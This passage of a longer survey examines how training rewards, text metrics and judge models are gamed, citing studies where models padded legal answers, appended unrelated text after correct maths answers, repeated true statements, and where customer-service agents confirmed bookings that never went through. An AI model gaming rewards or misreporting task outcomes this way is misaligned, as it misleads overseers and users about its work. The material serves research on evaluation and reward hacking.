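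Sahoo and Shenk also designed a diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, to detect responses that merely look lawyerly. It combines the same three features on a scale from 0 to 1. Training raised the average score from 0.84 to 0.98. Nearly all the responses, right or wrong, ended up close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good responses from bad. In practice it depended almost entirely on length, the feature that training had raised most. They conclude that a diagnostic for reward hacking must not share features with the reward.

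A second check tested whether citations had a plausible form, passing any case name in which each party's name had at least three letters. In the smaller test set, a program extracted 12 case names from the text generated after training, and all 12 passed. They included "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Some of the odd names may be genuine, since the program kept only one word per party and would have shortened *United States v. Scott* to "States v. Scott". Identifying the genuine ones would require searching a case database.

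Sahoo and Shenk propose several repairs but tested none of them. One is to reward correct answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the surface features, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so a correct answer would have to be worth more than 2 points for a short correct response to compete with a long empty one. They also suggest penalizing responses that leave out the answer, putting the answer first, and ending the length reward below the token limit.

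### Random text after a correct answer

Even when training rewards correct answers, the rest of a response can get worse. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop training from making a model's responses all alike. For each prompt, their method rewards a group of responses for quality and for differing from one another.

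The diversity score uses embeddings, so it measures more than surface wording. The score is log det(L + I), where L is the matrix of similarities between responses, I is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 4 − s², which is 3 if the responses are identical (s = 1) and 4 if they have nothing in common (s = 0).

Chen and colleagues preferred the determinant to a simpler score, the average distance between responses, because a model can raise that average by producing a few widely separated clusters. They tested both by asking a model 100 times to recommend a city. After training for quality alone, it chose Tokyo 97 times. With the average-distance reward, it chose New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. With the determinant, it named 11 cities, though it chose Budapest 45 times.

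On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the quality reward at first checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text. When asked how many coins Gretchen had, it correctly answered 110, then started on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The correct answer earned the quality reward, and the random text made the response different from the others in its group.

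Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity score by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that only relevant responses would score well. The model then added text that was superficially related to the prompt. In one response, it correctly worked out that Bobby's lunches and breaks came to five hours, then invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The added text shared a name and a style with the prompt but was still useless for answering the question.

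As with the nonsensical CommonGen sentences, an embedding-based score rose for useless differences in meaning. Chen and colleagues give one example of each failure and don't say how often each occurred.

Replacing the answer check with a learned reward model that scores the whole response solved the problem. On GSM8K, the model then solved 76.3% of problems on the first attempt, about the same as the 76.8% reached without the diversity reward. The share solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, a real benefit of varied responses.

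Even so, the balance between the two rewards was easy to upset. Chen and colleagues reduced the weight of the identity matrix from 1 to 0.1. For two responses, this increases the gap between the lowest and highest possible diversity scores from 0.29 to 1.75, so diversity counts about six times as much. On a test of following instructions, distinct-4 rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

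### Bonuses for correct answers only

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, used surface measures of diversity to train models on mathematics. They reasoned that a model that tries many approaches is more likely to find one that works. One version of their method, DIVER, rewards responses that have low BLEU overlap with the others in their group. Another rewards responses for the share of their formulas that appear in no other response.

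They expected the model to over-exploit these bonuses, because using unusual phrases is much easier than solving a hard problem. They therefore capped the bonus, reduced its weight as training went on, and paid it only to correct responses. To see whether the last condition mattered, they compared four rules:

- When only correct responses earned the bonus, accuracy improved and length stayed under control.
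- When all responses earned it, accuracy fell sharply and the responses became extremely long.
- When only wrong responses earned it, the same thing happened.
- When all responses earned it but long ones paid a penalty, the length stayed under control but accuracy was still poor.

The length penalty left the underlying problem in place. Any response could earn the bonus, so a wrong response could still outscore another wrong one by being unusual, and on a hard problem that may be the only comparison available. Giving the bonus only to correct responses fixes this. When every response in a group is wrong, they all score zero, so the bonus cannot push the model in any direction. A wrong response also cannot outscore a correct one, however varied it is.

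With this condition in place, a bonus based on BLEU, a crude measure of wording, improved test scores somewhat. The model trained with the bonus averaged 42.3 on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7 for the same kind of training without it. On three tests of general knowledge and science, it scored 58.4, compared with 55.2.

The condition alone would not have stopped the random endings that Chen and colleagues saw, because those responses were correct. Hu and colleagues report no such endings. A language model that ranked several systems' solutions, partly on relevance, put DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases, so such endings were probably rare. The cap and the shrinking weight may have helped by reducing the reward for extra variety.

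### True statements that explain nothing

Rewarding factual statements can also produce empty text. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to write a short explanation before answering a question. They used a method related to reinforcement learning that sorts the model's outputs into bins by score, trains the model to associate each bin with a marker, and then prompts it with the top bin's marker.

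One experiment rewarded a model for factual accuracy, as judged by a larger model. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the trained model wrote, "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." Repeating a true statement is an easy way to add more true statements to an answer.

Ramnath and colleagues then added a reward for lexical diversity, the product of distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4. The repeated sentence about the snow leopard scores 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9, or 0.22, while the same sentence written once scores 1.00. This reward penalizes repetition, but a model can score well by producing a single statement, and the explanations became incomplete. For a question about whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to experience hypothermia, the model only defined hypothermia. The definition is true and contains no repetition, but it leaves out how hot Venus is.

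A model rewarded for true statements can safely earn the reward with definitions, as it can with tautologies. Adding a diversity score then favours definitions that don't repeat words, like those in passage B, the empty argument.

The same diversity formula did no visible harm in the study's main experiments, where the other rewards measured whether the explanation was plausible, whether the final answer was correct, and how much the explanation raised another model's probability of the correct answer. A bare definition of hypothermia would earn little on that last measure if it didn't help answer the question about Venus. On five sets of questions, human annotators preferred only the explanations from this training in 67% to 83% of comparisons with a model given ordinary fine-tuning. Ramnath and colleagues show the failures only as examples, so the two experiments can't be compared numerically.

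### The cheapest feature

In all these cases, training raised whichever part of the score was easiest to raise, which was often length. Adding another sentence requires no knowledge of the subject, and a longer response has more room for legal terms, unusual phrases or new topics. Gao and colleagues mention the same pattern outside their main experiment, where optimized models gave very long answers to people who would have preferred short ones. But when repetition lowered the score, the easiest way to keep the score up was to write a single sentence.

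Which parts of a response get worse depends on what the reward leaves out. The legal reward ignored answers, and the model stopped giving them. The first GSM8K reward checked the answer but nothing after it, so the model kept giving answers but filled the rest of the response with unrelated text. The factuality reward measured truth but not relevance, and the model wrote true statements that didn't address the question. The theorem on unhackable proxies suggests that some gap of this kind will nearly always exist. Developers can reasonably guess which gap a model will learn to exploit by asking what a lazy writer would do for the same reward.

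### A floor instead of a maximum

Developers sometimes have a good reason to reward a surface feature. Reasoning models write long chains of thought, and words like "wait" often mark where a model goes back to check its work. In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) wanted to shorten these chains without losing the checking. Rewarding short responses made the model cut too much. On GSM8K, the average gap between such words grew from 105 tokens to 814, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%.

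Their remedy was a reward based on how often "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but" occur. If D is the number of these words divided by the number of tokens in a response, the reward is

min(0, D/D₀.₂ − 1)

D₀.₂ is the density that separates the lowest 20% of responses in the training data from the rest, about one such word in 225 tokens. A 900-token response scores −1 with none of these words, −0.5 with two, and 0 with four, which puts it exactly at the floor. With 40 it still scores 0. Words that stand close together count only once, so "wait, wait, but wait" counts as one.

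A floor leaves less to exploit because the reward stops rising once a response reaches it. If the reward were D itself, every additional "wait" would raise it, and training would favour the response with the most. Responses above the floor all score the same on this term, so only the other rewards distinguish them. In this case those were rewards for correct answers and for brevity, and the brevity reward discourages padding.

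The table shows how the height of the floor affected accuracy, averaged over five mathematics tests, and length, as a percentage of the original model's. The revised length reward gives no credit to wrong answers for being short, much as DIVER gives them none for being unusual.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.4 | 100 |
| Length reward | 76.9 | 57 |
| Length reward, floor at lowest 10% | 80.8 | 80 |
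| Length reward, floor at lowest 20% | 81.6 | 84 |
| Length reward, floor at lowest 40% | 81.0 | 97 |
| Revised length reward | 77.4 | 51 |
| Revised length reward, floor at lowest 20% | 82.1 | 72 |

Each of the three floors restored the lost accuracy. Raising the floor from the lowest 20% to the lowest 40% made the responses almost as long as the original model's but brought no further gain. Deng and colleagues conclude that the reward works by discouraging responses with no reflection, and that rewarding ever more reflection would not help. They didn't train a model with an unlimited reward for these words, so the case against maximizing them rests on this trend and on the arithmetic. They tested the floor only on a 7-billion-parameter model and on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers.

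A model can still meet the floor with empty words. A response of 225 tokens needs only one "but", which may introduce a real correction or an idle remark. The improved accuracy suggests that the words accompanied real checking here, probably because the reward for correct answers encouraged it. In a task without checkable answers, the same floor might produce one empty "wait" every 225 tokens. That would do much less damage than a text full of them, but it would not improve the reasoning.

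A limit on the reward for length only matters if the model can reach it. The legal reward also had a limit, since extra length beyond 308 words did not raise the score. But the 256-token cap stopped every response well before that point, so a longer response always scored higher.

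## Combined metrics and language models as judges

Word counts can miss meaningless text, so some researchers combine them with a measure of fluency, and others have a language model rate the text. Both methods need to detect nonsense and tautology, but a method that detects nonsense often misses tautology.

### Diversity and perplexity in one score

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

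PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 15 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 15 equally likely tokens. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can have a low perplexity and still be bad. Distinct-2 has the opposite weakness, because scrambled text rarely repeats a pair of words.

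Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, combine the two in a Fluency-Diversity Rate (FDR), where higher is better:

FDR = (distinct-2)² / ln(PPL)

FDR was designed to grade explanations of a program's predictions, such as why it classed someone as a good credit risk. Its designers prefer explanations that connect the reasons over ones that list each factor with its weight. In their example, the list has a perplexity of only 4.65 because it repeats one sentence pattern, but its distinct-2 is 0.62, so its FDR is 0.25. The connected version has a perplexity of 15.10 and a distinct-2 of 0.92, for an FDR of 0.31.

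FDR also detected repetition in a larger test on six datasets. Explanations from fixed templates averaged 0.20 to 0.27, and those written by GPT-4.1 averaged 0.28 to 0.46.

Word salad loses points because its perplexity is high, but the logarithm makes this penalty mild. Since ln(x²) = 2 ln(x), the score halves only when the perplexity is squared, for example from 15 to 225. The penalty for repetition is much stricter, since a fall in distinct-2 from 1.00 to 0.71 halves the score.

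Fluent tautology can do well on both terms. Cedro and Martens use a deliberately empty explanation, which includes the words "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction", to show that standard metrics can't detect empty text. It has a distinct-2 of 0.94 and a perplexity of 17.37. These figures also give it an FDR of 0.31, which equals the real explanation's score to two decimal places. This is only one example, so it shows that tautology can pass but not how often it would.

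Passage A, the report on the pump, would start at a disadvantage because its distinct-2 is 0.85, compared with 1.00 for passage B, the empty argument. If a language model gave passage B a perplexity of 50, passage A would need a perplexity below about 16.5 to get the higher FDR.

Cedro and Martens propose six more metrics. Five depend on how quickly perplexity falls as a text goes on. A program computes the perplexity of the first sentence, then of the first two, and so on, and fits the curve y = A·rˣ + C to the results. A small r means that earlier sentences quickly make the rest easier to predict. Each of the five metrics, for which lower scores are better, divides r by the square of one surface measure: distinct-2, the type-token ratio, the verb ratio, the density of connectives, or the density of cause-and-effect phrases.

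Cedro and Martens included r because they saw that a text made entirely of connectives would have a perfect connective density. But dividing by the square still gives a large advantage to the text with more of the feature. The empty explanation has a verb ratio of 0.19, compared with 0.104 for the real one, so the empty explanation's r would have to be more than 3.3 times as high as the real one's before the verb-adjusted metric ranked it lower.

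The remaining metric shuffles the sentences and measures how much the perplexity rises. This is a more promising test for boilerplate, whose sentences often fit in any order. In the credit example, shuffling raised the perplexity of the connected explanation by 52% and that of the list by 40%. But the gap isn't reliable: on a dataset about criminal risk assessment, explanations from one GPT-4.1 method averaged a 13% rise, slightly less than the 15% for a template. A tautological text could also pass if its sentences began with words like "therefore", which read oddly when shuffling moves them to the start of the text.

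### Word lists that pass as fluent text

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) directly attacks the use of perplexity to evaluate diffusion language models. These models start from a masked or random sequence and revise many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Researchers can't practically compute the probability such a model gives to a human text, so they usually let it generate samples and compute the samples' perplexity with an older model, GPT-2.

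Repetition would lower that perplexity, so many researchers also report unigram entropy, which is high when a sample spreads its tokens evenly over many types. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), for example, reports both. Much like FDR, the pair has one number for fluency and another for variety.

Franca and Tong built four generators that involve no training at all:

- One draws tokens at random from the most common ones in a collection of text.
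- Another writes half a text in this way and then copies it to make the other half.
- A third prints the most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again when it reaches the end of the list.
- The last joins common five-token phrases in random order.

The table compares the repeated list with human web text and text from Plaid, a trained diffusion model. MAUVE, in the last column, measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human texts.

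| Source | Perplexity (lower is better) | Entropy (higher is better) | MAUVE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Repeated list of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |

The list begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and", and the generator prints the same text every time. The generator still beats Plaid on both perplexity and entropy. On a second collection, a list of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, which was better than real text (56.9) and every diffusion model that Franca and Tong tested.

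The list probably gets a low perplexity because GPT-2 can predict it once it starts to repeat. Its entropy is high because entropy depends only on how often each token occurs.

Franca and Tong also show why perplexity favours a generator with little variety. If G is the generator, R is the scoring model and L is the length of a sample, then

ln(generative perplexity) = [H(G) + D(G‖R)] / L

H(G) is the entropy of the generator's whole output, and D(G‖R) measures how far that output is from the scoring model's distribution. A generator can therefore improve its score by becoming more realistic or by becoming less varied, and the score doesn't show which happened. A generator would get the best possible score by always printing the sequence to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. Unigram entropy doesn't correct for this because it measures variety within each sample, so a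 thousand copies of one varied sample would have the same average entropy as the original.

FDR would detect the repeated list because it counts bigrams. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, a repeated list of 400 tokens gives only 400 different bigrams out of 999, so its distinct-2 would be 0.40 and, at a perplexity of 19.6, its FDR would be about 0.05. The phrase generator would be harder to detect. Each of its phrases is real English, and 1,000 tokens need only 200 phrases from a bank that may hold 5,000, so its distinct-2 would probably stay fairly high. Franca and Tong report that its perplexity was in the range of trained models. Its nonsense would then satisfy both parts of the formula, though this is again an inference, not a measurement.

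All four generators failed on MAUVE and the other metrics that compare collections of texts. Franca and Tong add a compression-based metric that measures how many extra bits a compressor fitted to generated text needs to encode human text, and the reverse. These metrics need many samples, so they can be used to evaluate a model but not a single report. Whether they would detect tautology depends on the human texts used for comparison. A thousand versions of passage B would differ clearly from a thousand maintenance logs but might resemble a collection of annual reports.

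### Comparing a text with damaged copies

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, provide a safeguard that works on single texts, within a framework for grading creativity in short Persian literary writing. They measure originality by multiplying a text's perplexity by its distance from other texts on the same topic. High perplexity counts in a text's favour, the opposite of its role in FDR, so random words would look extremely original.

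To prevent this, CLIN includes a separate quality score. A program makes slightly damaged copies of a text by deleting words and shuffling neighbouring ones. It divides the average perplexity of the copies by that of the original to get a ratio, r, and the quality score is r/(1 + r). If the damage doesn't change the average perplexity, r is 1 and the score is 0.5. Good writing should score well above 0.5, since damaging it makes it harder to predict.

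The original texts averaged 0.848, which corresponds to copies with about 5.6 times the perplexity of the original. The average fell to 0.821 when Modarres and colleagues shuffled 10% of the words before scoring, and to 0.614 when they shuffled half. The score therefore falls for word salad, as they intended. They tested it only on shuffled text and didn't use it in their main analyses, because all their texts were well formed.

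The formula would not penalize a tautology. Shuffling "success still requires succeeding" into "requires success succeeding still" makes it harder to predict, as shuffling any other grammatical clause would. Passage B should therefore get a good quality score, and so should grammatical nonsense such as "The jurisdiction of the valve postulates an amicable quarantine." The cohesion check that Cahill and colleagues tried on BABEL essays might catch the valve sentence, but probably not passage B.

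### What readers call slop

These metrics start from a formula. Chantal Shaib, who led the study of syntactic templates, and her coauthors instead started from what readers dislike. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people who work in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology or philosophy to define "slop", the popular word for poor AI-generated text. They grouped the answers into seven faults under three themes:

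- **Information utility:** low density (little substance for the length) and irrelevance.
- **Information quality:** factual errors and bias.
- **Style quality:** poor structure (repetition and templates), incoherence and the wrong tone, which includes wordiness and needlessly complex vocabulary.

Passage B would be a clear case of low density. Nine of the experts cited irrelevance, the fault they mentioned most often.

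Five professional copy-editors tried out the categories. Three of them then each read 71 news articles and 41 short answers to search queries, and said whether each text as a whole was slop before marking its faults. Some of the articles were by people, since human writing can have the same faults.

The editors hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. They agreed better on where the problems were, with 64% to 80% of the passages they highlighted overlapping. On a measure less affected by how rare a label is, agreement reached 0.55 for density but only 0.24 for tone. Trained readers seem to judge fairly consistently whether a text lacks substance, at least compared with whether it is slop.

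All seven faults made a text more likely to be labeled slop, and irrelevance, low density and tone were among the strongest predictors. The most important faults varied with the text's purpose. They were errors and poor structure for the search answers, and mainly style, density and relevance for news.

Shaib and colleagues then tried to predict the label with standard metrics. They measured density with token entropy and propositional idea density, on which passage B scores about twice as high as passage A. They judged results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen slop text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best feature set used only syntax, such as the depth of sentence trees and the number of noun phrases, and reached 0.64 or 0.68 depending on the statistical method. Vocabulary features and the full set of standard metrics both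 did worse. The researchers had no reliable metric for relevance or coherence.

Language models did not solve the problem. Three of them received the same guide as the editors:

| | Share of texts labelled slop | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 34% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Precision is the share of a model's slop labels that matched the editors', and recall is the share of the texts the editors labelled as slop that the model also found. GPT-5's precision of 0.38 is hardly better than the 0.34 that random labelling would give.

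The editors' own disagreement weakens this comparison, because the kappa of 0.01 between GPT-5 and the editors is no worse than the kappa between some of the editors. That disagreement does not as easily explain why all three models used the label far less often than the editors did. Such leniency is a serious fault in a judge meant to filter out empty text.

GPT-5 also did poorly at finding the faulty passages. When prompted separately for each fault, it marked something in 80% of the news articles, close to the editors' 82%, but mostly highlighted different words from the editors. After training on the editors' marks, a small model, Qwen-7B, did about twice as well as GPT-5 had with the full guide, though its precision was only 0.32.

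### Judge models and pseudo-literary nonsense

Judge models have other known faults besides leniency. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) reviews evidence that they are less sensitive than people to small but meaningful differences, favour longer outputs, and sometimes favour outputs from their own model family. It is less clear whether they favour AI-written text in general.

Polished writing can hide missing substance from a judge model as well as from a person. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models wrote judgments for a Polish legal exam. GPT-4o, acting as the examiner, gave GPT-4.1's judgment 88 out of 100, but the researchers concluded that no model had written a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right legal provisions.

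Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested judge models on text closer to pure nonsense. According to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report carried by The Star, he began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then replaced the wording with increasingly far-fetched phrases, using references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. OpenAI's models rated each version out of 10 for literary quality.

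The most extreme versions made almost no sense. One included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", and the models rated it highly. Heilig found that the models consistently preferred nonsense to plainer text, even with reasoning turned on. He tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, so later models may behave differently.

Surface counts would not have done better than GPT-5.4. The plain text has a type-token ratio of 0.93, because "the" occurs twice, and the 17-word nonsense version scores 1.00. Both have a distinct-2 of 1.00, so FDR would depend entirely on perplexity and would almost certainly favour the plain text. This crude formula would probably be a better judge than GPT-5.4 on this test, but that conclusion does not carry over to Passage B, which uses familiar words.

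Heilig asked about literary quality, and three flat sentences about a street have little of it, so a high score for the nonsense doesn't prove that the models mistook it for information. Another result is much harder to defend as a matter of taste. The Star reports that the models' verdicts on an argument changed when he added nonsense to it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

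Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards, he noticed that GPT labeled some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that someone at OpenAI had taught it to recognize them. If so, the fix resembles the detector for BABEL essays, which learned to recognize one generator's output. It would also make the published phrases useless for testing later models.

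Tests on ordinary creative writing gave less dramatic results. Modarres and colleagues compared seven judge models with five human raters on 200 short Persian texts. On the human-written half, the models' scores had an average rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.40 for originality but only 0.07 for attractiveness. Showing the models scored examples, letting them vote or having them debate did not consistently help. The wording of the instructions strongly affected the scores. When the researchers paraphrased the question about how many ideas a text contained, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new scores had a correlation of 0.33 with its old ones.

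The number of different content words had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of elaboration (how much detail a text gives) across all the texts. On the human-written texts, this simple count matched the ratings for that one quality significantly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. But these texts were only a sentence or two long, so another content word often added another detail, and their writers weren't trying to raise the count.

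### Whether people judge any better

AFP asked Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge about Heilig's results. He agreed that nonsense can "short circuit" a model's judgment, but doubted that people are very different, since almost any form of intelligence will have blind spots and biases.

Psychologists have some evidence for this. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate the profundity of grammatical sentences that a program had assembled from vague buzzwords. On average, people found them at least somewhat profound. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers gave serious modern poems and deliberate nonsense poems, both written by people, similarly low ratings for making sense. Readers of poetry may not expect to understand every line, and a model trained on human writing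 may have learned the same tolerance.

A literary prize is a less certain example. In 2026 a panel of human judges chose "The Serpent in the Grove" as a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, ahead of 7,806 rivals. The New Statesman's *art against the machine* (2026) describes the story as allegedly written by AI. The newsletter post *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* calls its metaphors nonsensical, but adds that people write such prose too. Experienced readers liked the story, whoever wrote it, but they were judging fiction, so their decision is weak evidence of how they would grade a maintenance report.

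*The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that the name on a text also biases how both people and models judge its style.

Shevlin acknowledges that his comparison has a limit, because processes with little human oversight are "ripe for exploitation". His example is academic journals that use language models to review submissions. A writer who finds a phrase that raises a judge model's scores can use it on every journal that runs the same model, whereas a person who falls for a fine phrase does so once, and a colleague may not fall for it.

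### The same faults in metrics and reward models

Judge models grade finished systems and, increasingly, provide the reward in training. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are much the same thing. Both take a text and return a number meant to match human preferences, and both can give high scores to features that merely accompany good writing. Gehrmann cites studies in which such models favoured long answers, confident answers and good style over content, or changed their verdict with the order of the options. A related study, cited by Shaib and colleagues, found that reward models also give too much weight to jargon and vagueness, a bias that would favour boilerplate.

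The two research communities rarely cite each other's work. In Gehrmann's sample of papers, citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total. One result is that researchers overlook good tools. On a set of hard translation comparisons, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, the metric picked the better translation only 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

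In the 2010s, models trained with rewards based on word overlap produced awkward text full of the right words. Metrics based on meaning reduced this problem considerably, according to Gehrmann. But a fluent tautology has no awkward wording to correct, and irrelevant additions could still raise the embedding-based diversity scores that Chen and colleagues used as a reward.

Gehrmann thinks the two fields should share methods but keep their scores separate, because of Goodhart's law. Sahoo and Shenk reached a similar conclusion when the diagnostic score for their legal model saturated.

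### Repetition in stories written for a judge

An experiment with story writing shows the value of a separate measure. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short fiction. In the baseline, a judge model scored each story against a fixed list of criteria, and reinforcement learning raised that score.

The reward climbed steadily almost to its maximum. An outside judge, GPT-5.2, compared the trained model's stories with the untrained model's. The share of comparisons the trained model won rose early, then levelled off at around 55% to 65%. The trained model repeated n-grams more often, and a few of its stories contained stray words in other languages. It still won 57.5% of the time in the main comparison, so the training had made the stories somewhat better overall.

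Distinct-n could reveal that repetition because it wasn't part of the reward. The judge model had read every story and kept giving higher scores, even though the fault could be detected by counting repeated word sequences, without any understanding of fiction. If the developers had added distinct-n to the reward, the model being trained could have replaced the repeated phrases with synonyms, and the count would no longer have been a warning.

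Motwani and colleagues also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as character development. The score for that criterion kept rising for 200 steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked around step 100 and then fell. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with larger reward models.

To fix this, they added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half of the total weight. The judge also compared stories in pairs instead of scoring each one, so a story could only do well by beating others from the same stage of training. Training then remained useful for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the new model's story over the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a judge model can improve writing if its criteria keep changing. It doesn't show that the method would work against tautology,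 since a reader of fiction doesn't need a story to be informative.

### Checks that need the content

A more direct solution is to check whether the text is correct. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Gehrmann describes such verifiable rewards as a possible alternative to reward models, because the check involves little more than matching two strings. Neither passage B nor a page of word salad contains an answer to match. However, the check covers only the answer, so a model can still add any text after it, as Chen and colleagues found.

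Many tasks have a checkable outcome even when the text has no single right answer. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that handle customer service requests. An agent may greet the customer, describe its plan and politely confirm a booking that never went through. A judge model that reads only the conversation may count this as a success, but a program that checks the booking database will find no booking.

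Checking the database isn't always possible, for example when the only way to test a refund is to issue it. Quinn and colleagues therefore used cases with known outcomes to improve the judge's written instructions, then applied the new instructions to other cases without access to the database. The judge passed 17.3% of the failed attempts with generic instructions and 11.5% with the improved ones. That is a drop of about a third, though the paper describes it as roughly half. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is still weak, because the difference was only three cases and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

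Checking facts is harder for language models than checking a booking. Gehrmann gave language models a large collection of news summaries and asked whether the original article supported each one. The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.50 with human judgments. An older model trained specifically for the task reached 0.59.

Even a perfect fact-checker would approve a tautology, so a fact check needs to be paired with a test of whether the text tells the reader anything. The most direct test is to give the text to a reader and ask them questions about it.

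For the pump, suitable questions would be which part had jammed, when the pump stopped and who fixed it. Someone who has read passage A can answer all three, and someone who has read passage B can answer none. A language model could play the reader, which would make the test cheap enough to repeat. To allow for lucky guesses, the examiner can put the same questions to a reader who hasn't seen the text and subtract that score:

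information score = share correct with the text − share correct without it

Scrambling, synonyms and extra connectives can't raise this score unless they help the reader. Swapping "pump" and "valve" would lower it, but only if the examiner takes the correct answers from the maintenance log. If a program generated the questions and answers from the text alone, passage B could get full marks for its tautology, because the question might be "What does success require?" and the accepted answer "succeeding".

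Someone also has to decide what the reader needs to know and make sure the questions cover it. A writer who knows the questions in advance can answer them and leave out everything else, so the examiner should keep them secret and change them regularly. This takes more work than counting words, and it requires someone who knows the facts the text is supposed to report.
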